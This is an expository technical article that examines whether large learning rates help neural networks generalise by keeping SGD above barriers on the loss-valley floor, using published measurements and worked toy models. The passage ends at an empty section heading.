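# Large learning rates, barriers on the valley floor, and generalisation in neural network training

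## Learning rates, valleys and barriers: the terms and the claim

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training means searching for weights that make the function fit a set of examples. The training loss is the average, over those examples, of a number that grows with the network's error on each one. Almost all modern networks are trained with some variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lowers the loss through many small corrections to the weights. The learning rate sets the size of those corrections, and it affects both training speed and performance on new data. When two networks fit their training examples equally well, the one trained with a very small learning rate throughout often does worse on new data.

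In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) offered a geometric reason for this. They suggested that large steps keep the weights high on the sides of a valley in the loss, where they pass over obstacles on the valley's floor, while small steps leave the weights down near the obstacles. Whether that is right depends on several separate questions, and papers have used "valley" and "barrier" differently, so the definitions come first.

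### The update

At step t, SGD replaces the weights θ(t) with

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηg(t)

where η is the learning rate and g(t) is an estimate of the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. The minus sign makes the step go downhill.

A model with one weight θ predicts θx for an input x. It has two training examples, x = 1 with correct answer y = 3 and x = 2 with y = 4. If the loss on an example is half the squared error, its gradient is (θx − y)x. At θ = 1 the first example has gradient −2 and the second −4, so the average is −3. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, an update that uses both examples moves θ to 1.3, and the training loss falls from 2 to about 1.21. An update that uses only the first example moves θ to 1.2, and one that uses only the second moves it to 1.4.

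The batch size, B, is the number of training examples used to compute each gradient estimate. With a small random batch, the estimate equals the full training-set gradient on average but differs from it on nearly every step. This variation is called SGD noise. Full-batch gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, so it has no such noise. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

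How much the noise moves the weights depends on both the learning rate η and the batch size B. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017), approximated SGD by a continuous random process in which η and B matter only through the ratio η/B. When they trained the image classifier VGG-11 with η = 0.001 and B = 128, and again with both values five times as large, the two learning curves nearly coincided. The approximation assumes small steps, so it may not hold for the large ones that the claim is about. From here on, "noise scale" means η/B, though other papers define it differently. Smith and Le, in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), multiply the ratio by the size of the training set. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), call the ratio a temperature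 and use "noise scale" for a quantity that falls as the temperature rises.

Few people keep η fixed for a whole run. Using a noisy simulation on a bowl-shaped loss, the textbook chapter *Stochastic Gradient Descent* shows that at a constant rate the weights keep jittering around the minimum, and extra steps do not help. A tiny rate from the start would remove the jitter but make hardly any early progress. People therefore usually use a learning-rate schedule, which starts with a high η and lowers it by sudden cuts or a smooth decay. In practice, a "large learning rate" usually means a large rate early on and a small one at the end.

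Generalisation is performance on data not used in training. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call it the ultimate goal of training. They also stress that the loss of a deep network is non-convex, with many minima, saddle points and flat regions, so the final weights can depend on the path they took during training.

### Sliding, bouncing and diverging

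The simplest curved loss is ½ax², a parabola with its lowest point at x = 0 and curvature a. Its slope at x is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηa·x(t) = (1 − ηa)·x(t)

Every step multiplies x by the same number, 1 − ηa. With a = 10 and a start at x = 1, three learning rates behave like this:

| η | Multiplier | x over the first steps | Loss over the first steps |
|---|---|---|---|
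| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 5, 1.25, 0.31, 0.08 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | 5, 1.25, 0.31, 0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | 5, 11.25, 25.3, 57.0 |

When η is below 1/a, which is 0.1 here, x slides down one side of the parabola. At exactly 1/a, a single step reaches the bottom. Between 1/a and 2/a, x jumps across the bottom at each step and lands lower on the opposite side. At exactly 2/a, x flips between 1 and −1 for ever. Above 2/a, each jump lands higher than the last, and gradient descent diverges. LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter set out this rule for neural networks in the early 1990s in *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors*.

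The first two rows have identical losses at every step, so we can't distinguish sliding from bouncing by plotting the training loss. We have to look at the loss between steps.

A network has many weights, so its curvature is a matrix, the Hessian, which holds all the second derivatives of the training loss. Near the current weights, the Hessian's eigenvectors are directions in which the loss curves independently, and each eigenvalue corresponds to a in its own direction. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use the word in this strict sense and warn that other authors use it for other quantities. The stability limit for a given learning rate is a sharpness of 2/η, which is 40 for η = 0.05 and 8 for η = 0.25. LeCun and colleagues found largest eigenvalues between 80 and 250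 in a small digit-reading network, depending on its starting weights, so its largest safe learning rate was between about 0.008 and 0.025. Real losses are not parabolas, though, and full-batch gradient descent on a network tends to hover around the stability limit without diverging. Cohen and colleagues named this behaviour the edge of stability.

### Valley, floor and height

Suppose the parabola also has a second, nearly level direction with curvature 0.1. At η = 0.15 the multiplier is −0.5 in the steep direction and 0.985 in the level one. After ten steps, the steep coordinate has shrunk from 1 to about 0.001, changing sign at each step, while the level coordinate has fallen from 1 to 0.86. At η = 0.05 the level coordinate would have fallen only to 0.95.

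That shape is a valley, a region where the loss is steep in some directions (the walls) and nearly level in others. The floor is its lowest line or surface. The height of the weights is how far their loss exceeds the loss on the floor below them. The floor can't be observed directly in a space of millions of dimensions, so Xing and colleagues estimated its loss. They computed the full training loss at ten points along a straight segment from the weights before an update to the weights after it, and took the lowest value. Their estimate of the height is the average loss at the two ends of the segment minus that value.

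On the parabola, the first step at η = 0.15 goes from x = 1 to x = −0.5 and passes over the bottom, so the height is (5 + 1.25)/2 − 0 = 3.125. The first step at η = 0.05 stops before the bottom, so its lowest point is its endpoint, but the formula still gives a height of 1.875. A positive height is therefore not enough to prove a bounce; the loss must also dip in the middle of the segment.

The bounce on the parabola also dies out within a few steps. If a network's weights stay high on the valley walls for thousands of updates, something has to keep pushing them back up. Noise could do this, and so could a sharpness near the stability limit.

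### Several kinds of barrier

A barrier on the valley floor is a rise in the loss that anything moving along the floor would have to climb. Suppose the floor rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then falls to 0.1 over many updates, while the weights bounce between the two walls at a height of 0.8 above the floor. The loss at the weights goes from 1.0 up to 1.3 and down to 0.9. Yet the loss dips in the middle of each update, because the update crosses the valley.

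Xing and colleagues define a barrier crossing as an update where the loss at some point between the start and the end is higher than at both. The run just described passes a barrier on the valley floor without any barrier crossings. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) applies the same formula to the weights at the ends of two different epochs, hundreds of updates apart. Over a segment that long, the loss can be higher partway along than at both ends, even if this happens in no single update.

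In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "valley" more broadly, to mean a whole family of solutions. They trained networks repeatedly from one starting point and found that the finished networks fell into separate clusters, with the loss rising along the straight paths between them. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, describe a barrier with almost no rise in loss. Curvature increases along a low-loss path between two minima, and training noise pushes the weights back towards the ends.

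| Term | Where to look | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier on the floor | The lowest points beneath successive updates | The floor rises, then falls |
| Barrier crossing | The segment covered by one update | A point with higher loss than both ends |
| Barrier between solutions | A path joining two trained networks | A rise in loss or error along the path |
| Entropic barrier | A low-loss path joining two minima | Curvature rises and noise pushes the weights back |

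Evidence about one of these may not apply to another. For example, a barrier between two trained networks need not lie near the path either followed during training.

### Climbing out or passing above

In the older account, noise helps by letting the weights climb out of valleys. Finnoff's *Diffusion Approximations for the Constant Learning Rate Backpropagation Algorithm* showed in the early 1990s that training on one example at a time behaves like full-batch training when η is very small. At larger rates, training on single examples adds a random drift that can carry the weights out of shallow minima. This "quasi-annealing" drift is named by analogy with the heat that shakes a cooling metal out of poor arrangements. On three of Finnoff's four test problems, full-batch training got stuck in a local minimum and did much worse. Textbooks such as *Optimization and Deep Learning* still list escape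 from local minima among the benefits of small batches. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) derives formulas for the average time SGD needs to leave a valley.

Yang and colleagues tested a recent form of the claim on handwritten digits. They stopped an SGD run at various moments and continued from each with noise-free full-batch descent, which settles into whatever valley the weights occupy. The later a branch started, the flatter its valley and the lower its test loss, up to a point after which all branches reached much the same solution. The researchers concluded that SGD moves between valleys early in training and then stays in one.

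Xing and colleagues disagreed with the older account of the path SGD takes during training. In their measurements, SGD almost never crossed a significant barrier, because it bounced between the valley walls above the floor. They also argued that the learning rate controls the height above the floor, while the noise from small batches moves the weights along the valley. These separate roles are incompatible with the view that only the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, matters.

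A low count of barrier crossings does not rule out climbing. A run that takes a hundred small steps up a hill and a hundred down the other side adds at most one crossing to the count, at the summit.

### The four links

The claim that large learning rates improve generalisation because they let training pass above barriers combines several linked claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

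1. Large steps keep SGD high above the floor. Measuring the height at several learning rates is the obvious test, but noise lifts the weights too. In the small-step model of Jastrzębski and colleagues, the average loss near a minimum grows in proportion to η/B. To credit the step size itself, an experiment has to hold η/B constant while η changes, or remove the noise with full-batch training.

2. The floor has barriers. Tracing the lowest points beneath successive updates can reveal bumps, though only on the line SGD happened to fly over. There may be a way round a short distance to the side, in one of millions of other directions. A search for a low path past each bump would settle whether it is an obstacle.

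3. Height lets SGD avoid them. This needs an intervention: copy the weights in the middle of a run, continue one copy with a large η and one with a small η, and see whether the second stalls. Height alone guarantees nothing. If the loss is f(u) + 5x², with u running along the floor and x across it, the slope along the floor is the same at every height, and bouncing in x gives no help against a bump in f. Height matters only if the bump changes shape higher up the walls. Xing and colleagues also reported that their small-rate runs did not cross the barriers they expected them to meet, and guessed that such runs find other directions.

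4. Passing above barriers leads to solutions that generalise better. Xing and colleagues inferred this from the known correlation between small learning rates and poor generalisation, and did not test it directly.

That correlation has other possible causes, and at least one needs no barriers. Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, built a regression problem with two weights, three random training examples and a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum. Three times in four, two of the examples coincide, and the training loss then counts errors in one weight twice as heavily as errors in the other, although both matter equally on new data. Very small steps correct the overcounted weight first. If training stops at a fixed small loss, the remaining error is mostly in the undercounted weight, where the same training loss means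 a higher test loss. Large steps overshoot back and forth in the overcounted weight while they correct the other one, and a small step then corrects the overcounted weight. At the same training loss, the run that started with large steps has about half the test loss.

Better test accuracy after a large learning rate is therefore consistent with the 2018 claim, but also with other explanations. Supporting the last link would require runs that have the same training loss and noise scale but differ in whether they passed a particular barrier.

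## Measurements along the path of training

The evidence for the 2018 claim comes from measurements taken while networks trained. Xing and colleagues used plain SGD, without the momentum term that carries part of each step into the next. They trained three types of image classifier: VGG-11, ResNet-56 (a 56-layer network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers) and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, the simplest design, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer). The training images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in many more classes). Most of the main results are for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, with B = 100 and η fixed at 0.1.

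For each update they examined, they estimated the loss on the valley floor from ten points along the step. They also recorded the straight-line distance of the weights from their starting point and the cosine of the angle between successive gradient estimates, which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Each update used 100 images, but they computed each loss value on the whole training set, so tracing one epoch of 450 updates took more than 4,000 passes through the data.

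### The path with noise and without it

Xing and colleagues first used full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise, and plotted the first 40 updates of VGG-11. From about update 15, the loss between consecutive points looked like a parabola with its lowest point partway along. The cosine turned negative at around the same time and was close to −1 by about update 20, so the weights were jumping back and forth between two walls. Meanwhile, the lowest points on successive segments fell steadily. The researchers compared this to a quadratic valley where η lies between 1/a and 2/a in the steepest direction and below 1/a in the others, so the weights bounce across the valley while sliding along it.

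SGD also produced parabolas, but the cosine was less negative than in full-batch descent. After 40 updates the weights were about 1.7 from their starting point, compared with about 1.4 for full-batch descent. The lowest points of the parabolas rose and fell from one update to the next, whereas in the full-batch run they had declined smoothly. Xing and colleagues interpreted these fluctuations as barriers on the valley floor, and suggested that they would obstruct any run that travelled close to it.

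They also varied the learning rate and the batch size separately. Larger batches made the cosine more negative, while changing the learning rate had no significant effect on it. They took this as evidence that small batches move the weights along the valley in a way that a larger learning rate can't easily match.

But the cosine would change with batch size even if the route along the valley stayed the same. Suppose the true gradient exactly reverses between two steps, and each estimate adds independent noise whose squared length is three times that of the true gradient. The cosine is then about −1/(1 + 3) = −0.25. A batch four times as large cuts the squared length of the noise to a quarter, and the cosine becomes about −1/(1 + 0.75) = −0.57. This calculation does not involve the learning rate. Noisy gradient estimates would produce the pattern that Xing and colleagues found on almost any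 valley, so the pattern is weak evidence about exploration.

### Crossings

Next they counted barrier crossings over whole epochs. The MLP trained on MNIST for 40 epochs, and the other two networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 100.

| Epoch | Crossings, VGG-11 | Crossings, ResNet-56 | Crossings, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 25 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 13 | 23 | – |

Each figure is a count out of 450 updates, so even the largest is only about 5%. Counts for each of the first 40 epochs of VGG-11 were similar, with no crossings in most epochs and a few towards the end. The researchers described the slices of the loss on Tiny ImageNet as "weird-looking", but they found no barriers between consecutive updates.

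These counts are good evidence that single steps rarely jump over a hump. Xing and colleagues added that the humps they did find were insignificant because their heights were far smaller than the loss at that point in training. This is harder to accept, because the appendix defines the height of a hump as the average loss at the two ends minus the lowest loss on the segment, which is also their formula for the height above the valley floor. If the loss is 1.0 at both ends of an update and 1.5 in the middle, the lowest loss is 1.0, so the formula gives a height of 0 for a hump of 0.5. Unless the formula is a misprint, it can't establish that the humps were small.

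Barrier crossings became more common as the weights moved closer to the valley floor. In VGG-11, the average height fell from 0.0625 in epoch 1 to 0.0025 in epoch 100, while the number of crossings rose from 0 to 13. This fits the idea that staying higher above the floor helps a run avoid barriers. But many other things change over those epochs, including the loss, so comparing runs at different heights at the same stage of training would be more informative.

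### Apparent bumps on a level floor

The argument that the valley floor has barriers relies on the line joining the lowest points of the segments. But a segment's lowest point may not lie on the floor, because a straight line can pass to one side of the floor.

Take a loss of 5x² + 5y², with a third weight z that has no effect on it. The floor is the line x = y = 0, and the loss there is 0 everywhere. At η = 0.2, which is the stability limit for this loss, full-batch descent from (1, 0.2) jumps to (−1, −0.2) and back for ever. Every segment passes exactly through the bottom, so the measured floor is 0 each time. Now let sampling noise shift y a little at each step:

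| Update | From (x, y) | To (x, y) | Lowest loss on the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | (−1, 0.6) | 0.77 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.6) | (1, 0) | 0.41 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (−1, −0.8) | 0.69 |

The floor is perfectly level and has no barrier, but on a plot it would seem to drop from 0.77 to 0.41 and then climb back to 0.69.

The effect grows with the number of steep directions. Suppose ten directions have the same curvature a, the weights are jittering around the floor, and η = 1/a. Each update then moves the weights to a new random point that doesn't depend on the old one. On average, the lowest loss on the segment between two such points is about 45% of the loss at the ends. This lowest loss also varies between updates, with a standard deviation of nearly half its average, so a plot of it would look jagged.

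This undermines the contrast between full-batch descent and SGD. Full-batch descent bounces along nearly the same line, so its lowest points sit close together and trace a smooth curve, while SGD crosses the valley on a slightly different line each time. Even on a smooth floor, we should expect the lowest points to decline steadily for full-batch descent and jump about for SGD, the pattern Xing and colleagues saw.

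The small number of sample points isn't the problem, because on a parabola the value at the nearest of ten evenly spaced points exceeds the minimum by at most about 1% of the parabola's height.

The valley floor may still have barriers. One test would be to start from each lowest point and minimise the loss over all the steep directions at once, which would bring the estimate down to the true floor. Another would be to return to the same weights and repeat the stretch of training with different random batches, since a real barrier should show up in the same place.

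### Missing crossings at small learning rates

If a large learning rate carries SGD over barriers, SGD with a small one should run into them. Xing and colleagues drew the same conclusion and tested it, but found that "this was not the case". They supposed that SGD could in theory cross the barriers but doesn't, "because probably there exist other directions in such regions" along which the loss can keep falling.

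If that guess is right, the bumps do not block training. A run near the valley floor goes round them, while a run high on the walls passes over them and avoids the detour. The claim would then have to be that going round leads to worse solutions than going over, which the path measurements do not test.

If the bumps instead appear only because the segments miss the valley floor, there was no barrier to cross at any learning rate. This explains the missing crossings without assuming side routes.

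The expectation itself also has a problem, because a long climb in short steps adds at most one crossing. Small-rate runs could have climbed several broad barriers without this being visible in the count, so the result neither supports nor refutes the idea that such runs meet obstacles.

Xing and colleagues kept the mechanism anyway, citing earlier papers that had linked small learning rates to poor generalisation. But the mechanism was supposed to explain that link, so the link can't count as a test of it.

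### How the height depends on the learning rate

To test whether the learning rate controls the height, Xing and colleagues averaged their height estimate over whole epochs at two learning rates. These are the figures for VGG-11, with the ratio between them added:

| η | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.0199 | 0.0104 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 | 0.0035 | 0.0011 |
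| Ratio | 6.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The larger learning rate gave a greater height in every epoch. ResNet-56 at η = 0.3 showed the same decline over training, from 0.0380 to 0.0017.

However, the height estimate depends on the length of the step as well as the position of the weights. For example, if the weights are at x = 1 on the parabola 5x², the true height is 5. With η = 0.001, the next update reaches x = 0.99 and the loss falls to 4.90. The formula gives a height of 0.05, a hundredth of the true one, because the segment is too short to get near the bottom. A small learning rate therefore produces a small measured height even when the weights are high on the wall. The estimate works better when the loss dips in the middle of the segment, as it did for most updates in this study.

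Noise also contributes. If the two runs had the same batch size, as seems likely, doubling η also doubled the noise scale η/B. In the small-step model, the typical distance from the bottom is proportional to √η and the typical random step is proportional to η. The difference in loss between the two ends of a segment, and with it the measured height, then grows as η to the power 1.5, so doubling η multiplies the height by about 2.8. The ratios of 3.0 and 2.3 late in training are close to that. The ratio of 6.1 in epoch 1 is well above it, but the model does not apply at that stage because the weights are still descending quickly.

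The first part of the claim, that large steps keep the weights off the valley floor, is better supported by another full-batch run of VGG-11 than by the table of heights. In that run, the cosine between successive gradients stayed close to −1 for 1,500 updates, which indicates that the weights kept bouncing between the valley walls. On an exact parabola the bounce would have died out long before that, and the gentle slope along the floor would have pushed the cosine towards 1. Full-batch descent has no sampling noise, so the run suggests that large steps alone can sustain the bounce. A sharpness near the stability limit 2/η could explain this, as in the edge-of-stability behaviour that Cohen and colleagues described three years later.

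### What sort of noise

The 2018 paper has appeared with different abstracts, which emphasise different explanations. In one, Xing and colleagues credited the "covariance structure" of mini-batch noise (which weights it moves together, and how strongly) with letting SGD explore while avoiding barriers. In the abstract on the website of Mila, the Quebec AI institute to which all four researchers belonged, the main finding is that SGD bounces between the valley walls. If the structure of the noise is responsible, a large learning rate with the wrong noise should fail.

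To test this, Xing and colleagues added isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, to full-batch gradient descent. They set its variance at a tenth or a twentieth of the largest gradient variance in the network at the start of training. In all three types of network, the runs with this noise got stuck at a higher training loss than full-batch descent without noise, and did worse on held-out validation images.

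The experiment changed both the amount and the structure of the noise. It gave every weight noise scaled to the largest variance in the network, even weights whose gradients hardly vary between batches. The final weight vector had length 82 for SGD and 87 for full-batch descent, but 369 and 443 for the two levels of isotropic noise. Noise that moves the weights this far is hard to compare with mini-batch noise. A fairer test would give both kinds of noise the same total strength.

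These runs also show that distance from the start is a poor measure of useful exploration, since those with isotropic noise travelled much further than SGD and had the worst results. Xing and colleagues had taken the greater distance covered by SGD as a sign that it explored better than full-batch descent.

One observation from this experiment is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. When a run with isotropic noise got stuck, neither lowering the learning rate nor switching to noise-free descent brought the loss down, but switching to SGD did. This resembles the older account, in which mini-batch noise frees the weights from places they could not leave by following the true gradient. Another possible explanation is that the networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. In the layers that use it, only the direction of the weight vector affects the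 output, so a step of a given size has less effect on a long vector than on a short one. If the weight vectors were long, the noise-free runs may have been progressing very slowly rather than stuck.

Xing and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why the structure of mini-batch noise might help. For the usual classification loss, the Hessian H is the sum of the covariance C of the per-example gradients, a term made from the average gradient, and a term that depends on the second derivatives of the predicted probabilities. They argued that H and C are almost equal near a minimum, so the noise is strongest in the steepest directions and pushes the weights out of narrow regions. They did not test this experimentally.

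The curvature and the average squared gradient are unlikely to be equal. For instance, when a two-class network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, that training example adds 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 to the curvature with respect to the network's output score, but only 0.01² = 0.0001 to the average squared gradient, a 99-fold difference. Noise may still be stronger in steep directions than in flat ones, and their argument requires only that.

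### Steps along the sharpest directions

*A Walk with SGD* measured the loss along the direction of the update. *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2018) instead computed the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian during training and the corresponding eigenvectors, the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. The experiments mainly used a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation and a small four-layer network called SimpleCNN, both on CIFAR-10.

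Sharpness rose quickly at the start of training, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. With a larger learning rate or a smaller batch, the peak came earlier and was lower. In one run of SimpleCNN with η = 0.005, sharpness reached about 160, so ηa was about 0.8. That is well below the stability limit of 2, but at this value a single step goes most of the way to the bottom of the parabola.

They then measured how SGD's steps along the sharpest direction change the loss. At each iteration in the first six epochs, with η = 0.01 and B = 128, they moved the weights along this direction only, by SGD's step or a multiple of it, and averaged the change in loss over ten random batches. A step twice as long as SGD's raised the loss by 2.1% in SimpleCNN and 3% in ResNet-32, and a step four times as long raised it by 11.1% and 13.1%. Steps half or a quarter as long lowered it by about 2% in SimpleCNN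 and 0.5% in ResNet-32. SGD's own step left the loss roughly unchanged. On a parabola without noise, such a step lands at the same height on the opposite wall.

These steps matter because the gradients are partly aligned with the sharp directions. The average cosine between a batch's gradient and the sharpest directions peaked at 0.2 to 0.4, depending on the learning rate and the network. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along one such direction, here 4% to 16%. The share along a random direction in a space of this size would be almost zero.

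This result, from a different measurement, supports the picture of weights bouncing between walls. Jastrzębski and colleagues described the finding of *A Walk with SGD* as related. Their results also help to judge how much sideways misses could have created false bumps. The loss was much flatter along the third-sharpest direction than along the sharpest. If there are only one or two very steep directions, the false bumps should be smaller than in the example with ten equally steep ones. But two steep directions are enough to produce false bumps, as the table of three updates shows.

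Bouncing also affected where the weights went. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained SimpleCNN for four epochs, then continued with modified versions of SGD. When they removed the part of each step along the sharpest direction, the network reached about the same loss as with ordinary SGD, but in a sharper region. When they kept only that part, the network moved to a less sharp region, but the loss went up. So bouncing along the sharpest direction steers SGD away from sharp regions, which would let the learning rate influence the final solution even without barriers on the valley floor.

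### Bouncing and accuracy

Xing and colleagues tried to use their account to improve training. They reasoned that the weights sink towards the valley floor as training goes on, so the learning rate should rise over time to keep them clear of barriers, and fall only at the end. They proposed a "trapezoid" schedule, in which the learning rate rises once, stays level and then falls. They compared it with a schedule of sudden cuts and with Leslie Smith's earlier cyclical schedule, in which the learning rate goes up and down repeatedly. After tuning each schedule separately, they found that the trapezoid did at least as well as the cyclical schedule, and that schedules with a rising phase might be slightly better than sudden cuts.

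The result shows that repeated cycles are unnecessary. It is weak evidence for barriers, since a longer spell at a high learning rate could give a slight gain for several reasons. Jastrzębski and colleagues found something similar when they trained with η = 0.1 for 10, 20, 40 or 80 epochs before cutting it to 0.01. When the first stage was short, sharpness grew after the learning rate dropped, and the final validation accuracy was lower. That fits the view that a large learning rate keeps the weights out of sharp regions at least as well as the view that height above the valley floor lets them cross barriers.

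Xing and colleagues also tracked sharpness and validation accuracy through training at a fixed learning rate. Sharpness fell for most of the run and rose towards the end, when accuracy slipped. They called the correlation between the two mild. They measured sharpness with batch normalisation in training mode, and noted that the values were much larger in the mode used for validation.

The most direct evidence on whether bouncing improves accuracy comes from Nudged-SGD, a version of SGD that Jastrzębski and colleagues modified to use a smaller learning rate along the few sharpest directions and the ordinary one everywhere else. If bouncing high on the steep walls leads to good solutions, taking smaller steps across those walls should harm generalisation. They trained ResNet-32 with η = 0.01, reduced to 0.0001 in the sharpest directions. The table compares the results with those of ordinary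 SGD. The size of the Hessian here is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues, estimated from the largest fifty.

| Run | Size of the Hessian | Test accuracy | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, η = 0.005 | 678 | 86.0% | 18.9 |
| SGD, η = 0.01 | 272 | 86.6% | 22.9 |
| Nudged-SGD, η = 0.01 | 1,018 | 87.3% | 21.1 |
| SGD, η = 0.1 | 24 | 88.0% | 50.7 |

Among the ordinary runs, a larger learning rate goes with a flatter region, a greater distance from the start and better accuracy, as the 2018 claim would predict. The nudged run breaks this pattern. It ended about as far from the start as ordinary SGD at the same learning rate and in a far sharper region, yet did slightly better on test images. With the learning rate reduced in the twenty sharpest directions, test accuracy reached 88%, the same as ordinary SGD at η = 0.1, although the size of the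 Hessian was about 1,100, compared with 24 for ordinary SGD.

The nudged run probably overshot much less than ordinary SGD. Its sharpness peaked at about 8,000, but its learning rate in the sharpest directions was 0.0001, so ηa was at most about 0.8 and a step along the true gradient would stop short of the bottom. For ordinary SGD with η = 0.01, sharpness peaked at about 150, which makes ηa about 1.5, enough for a step to land on the opposite wall. Nobody reported heights for these runs, though, and some bouncing may have remained in the nudged run because the researchers recomputed the sharpest directions only at the start of each epoch.

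The result also has limits. Each figure is an average of two runs. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, ordinary and nudged runs generalised about equally well. On the other datasets, the nudged version trained faster but did not always generalise better. With momentum, final accuracy also differed little. Still, on CIFAR-10 a run that took much smaller steps in the sharpest directions matched the accuracy of one with a learning rate ten times as large, so strong bouncing in those directions was not necessary for good generalisation there.

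## Models of how a large step stays high and passes a barrier

The path measurements did not settle whether the step size or the noise keeps the weights off the valley floor, or whether being off the floor gets them past any barriers. In a model with only two weights, we can write down the valley floor exactly and follow every update, so we can use such models to find what must be true for the 2018 claim to hold.

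### How high noise alone keeps the weights

Take the parabola ½ax² and add random noise with mean zero and variance σ² to every gradient. One update is then

x(t+1) = (1 − ηa)·x(t) − η·noise

The noise does not depend on x, so each update multiplies the average of x² by (1 − ηa)² and adds η²σ². After enough updates the shrinking and the adding balance, and the average of x² settles at ησ²/(a(2 − ηa)). Multiplying by ½a gives the average height above the floor:

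height = ησ² / (2(2 − ηa))

For small steps, ηa is negligible and the height is about ησ²/4. With a = 10 and σ² = 1, the two expressions compare like this:

| η | Height | Small-step estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0375 |
| 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Tripling η from 0.05 to 0.15 raises the height ninefold. At η = 0.2, the stability limit, the height has no bound.

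The variance σ² is proportional to 1/B, so the small-step estimate depends only on η/B, as Jastrzębski and colleagues found in their small-step model. The full formula also depends on η separately. Tripling both η and B, from η = 0.05 with σ² = 1 to η = 0.15 with σ² = ⅓, leaves η/B the same but raises the height from 0.017 to 0.05 in a steep direction. In a gentle direction with a = 0.1, the same change raises the height by less than 1%. At fixed η/B, a larger step therefore raises the height noticeably only in directions steep enough to bring ηa close to 2.

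The height also depends on the batch size B, and halving B doubles it. So on a parabola, the learning rate and the batch size do not have the separate roles that Xing and colleagues gave them.

### A ridge and a hill

Now let the floor run along a second weight, z, sloping gently downhill with a ridge across it:

loss = 5x² − 0.02z + 0.01·exp(−z²/0.02)

The ridge is a bell curve with height 0.01 and standard deviation 0.1. Its steepest slope is 0.061, while the floor's downhill slope is only 0.02, so the net slope at the steepest point is 0.041 uphill. Noise-free gradient descent arriving from the left stalls at about z = −0.22, with a rise of only about 0.005 in front of it.

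This ridge rises by the same amount at every height on the wall, so being high on the wall does not help the weights cross it. With noise in x at η = 0.19, the weights average 0.95 above the floor, nearly two hundred times the rise they need to pass, but they stall in exactly the same place. Only noise along z could carry them over the ridge.

The ridge becomes passable if it fades higher up the walls:

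loss = 5x² − 0.02z + 0.01·exp(−z²/0.02)·exp(−x²/0.02)

This is a small round hill in the middle of the valley floor. At x = 0 nothing has changed. At x = ±0.2 the hill's slope is only 13.5% of its value at x = 0, or at most 0.008, so the path there is downhill all the way. Weights that kept jumping between x = 0.2 and x = −0.2 would therefore get past a hill that stops weights on the floor.

A small step loses this advantage quickly. If the weights start at x = 0.2, z = −0.15 and training continues without noise at η = 0.01, each update shrinks x by about 10%. After 20 updates x is about 0.02, while z has hardly moved. The weights are now on the front slope of the hill, and they slide back to z = −0.22 and stay there.

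What about noise? If x varies at random with the spread from the height formula, the average slope along z decides whether the weights move forward. These are the averages at the steepest part of the hill, again with σ² = 1 and noise only in x:

| η | Average height | Share of the hill's slope that remains | Net slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.017 | 87% | 0.033 uphill |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 71% | 0.023 uphill |
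| 0.15 | 0.15 | 50% | 0.010 uphill |
| 0.19 | 0.95 | 22% | 0.006 downhill |

The sign changes at about η = 0.18, not far below the stability limit. At η = 0.15, the weights are on average fifteen times as high as the hill but still do not get past it.

The reason is that random noise often leaves x near zero, where the hill's slope is at full strength. At η = 0.16 the average height with noise is 0.2, the same as for a regular jump between 0.2 and −0.2. But 45% of the hill's slope remains with noise and the way is uphill, while 13.5% remains with the regular jump and the way is downhill. Measuring the height, as Xing and colleagues did, therefore isn't enough to tell whether a run passes a barrier.

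On a plain parabola with a = 10, noise-free descent at η = 0.2 jumps between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. On this loss, the hill makes the valley slightly less steep, so each jump near the hill is a little shorter than the last. As x shrinks, the hill's slope grows, and the weights stall at about z = −0.14 and slide back. The weights can pass a barrier this way only if the barrier fades within the width of the swing and something keeps renewing the swing.

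### Averaging the loss over the noise

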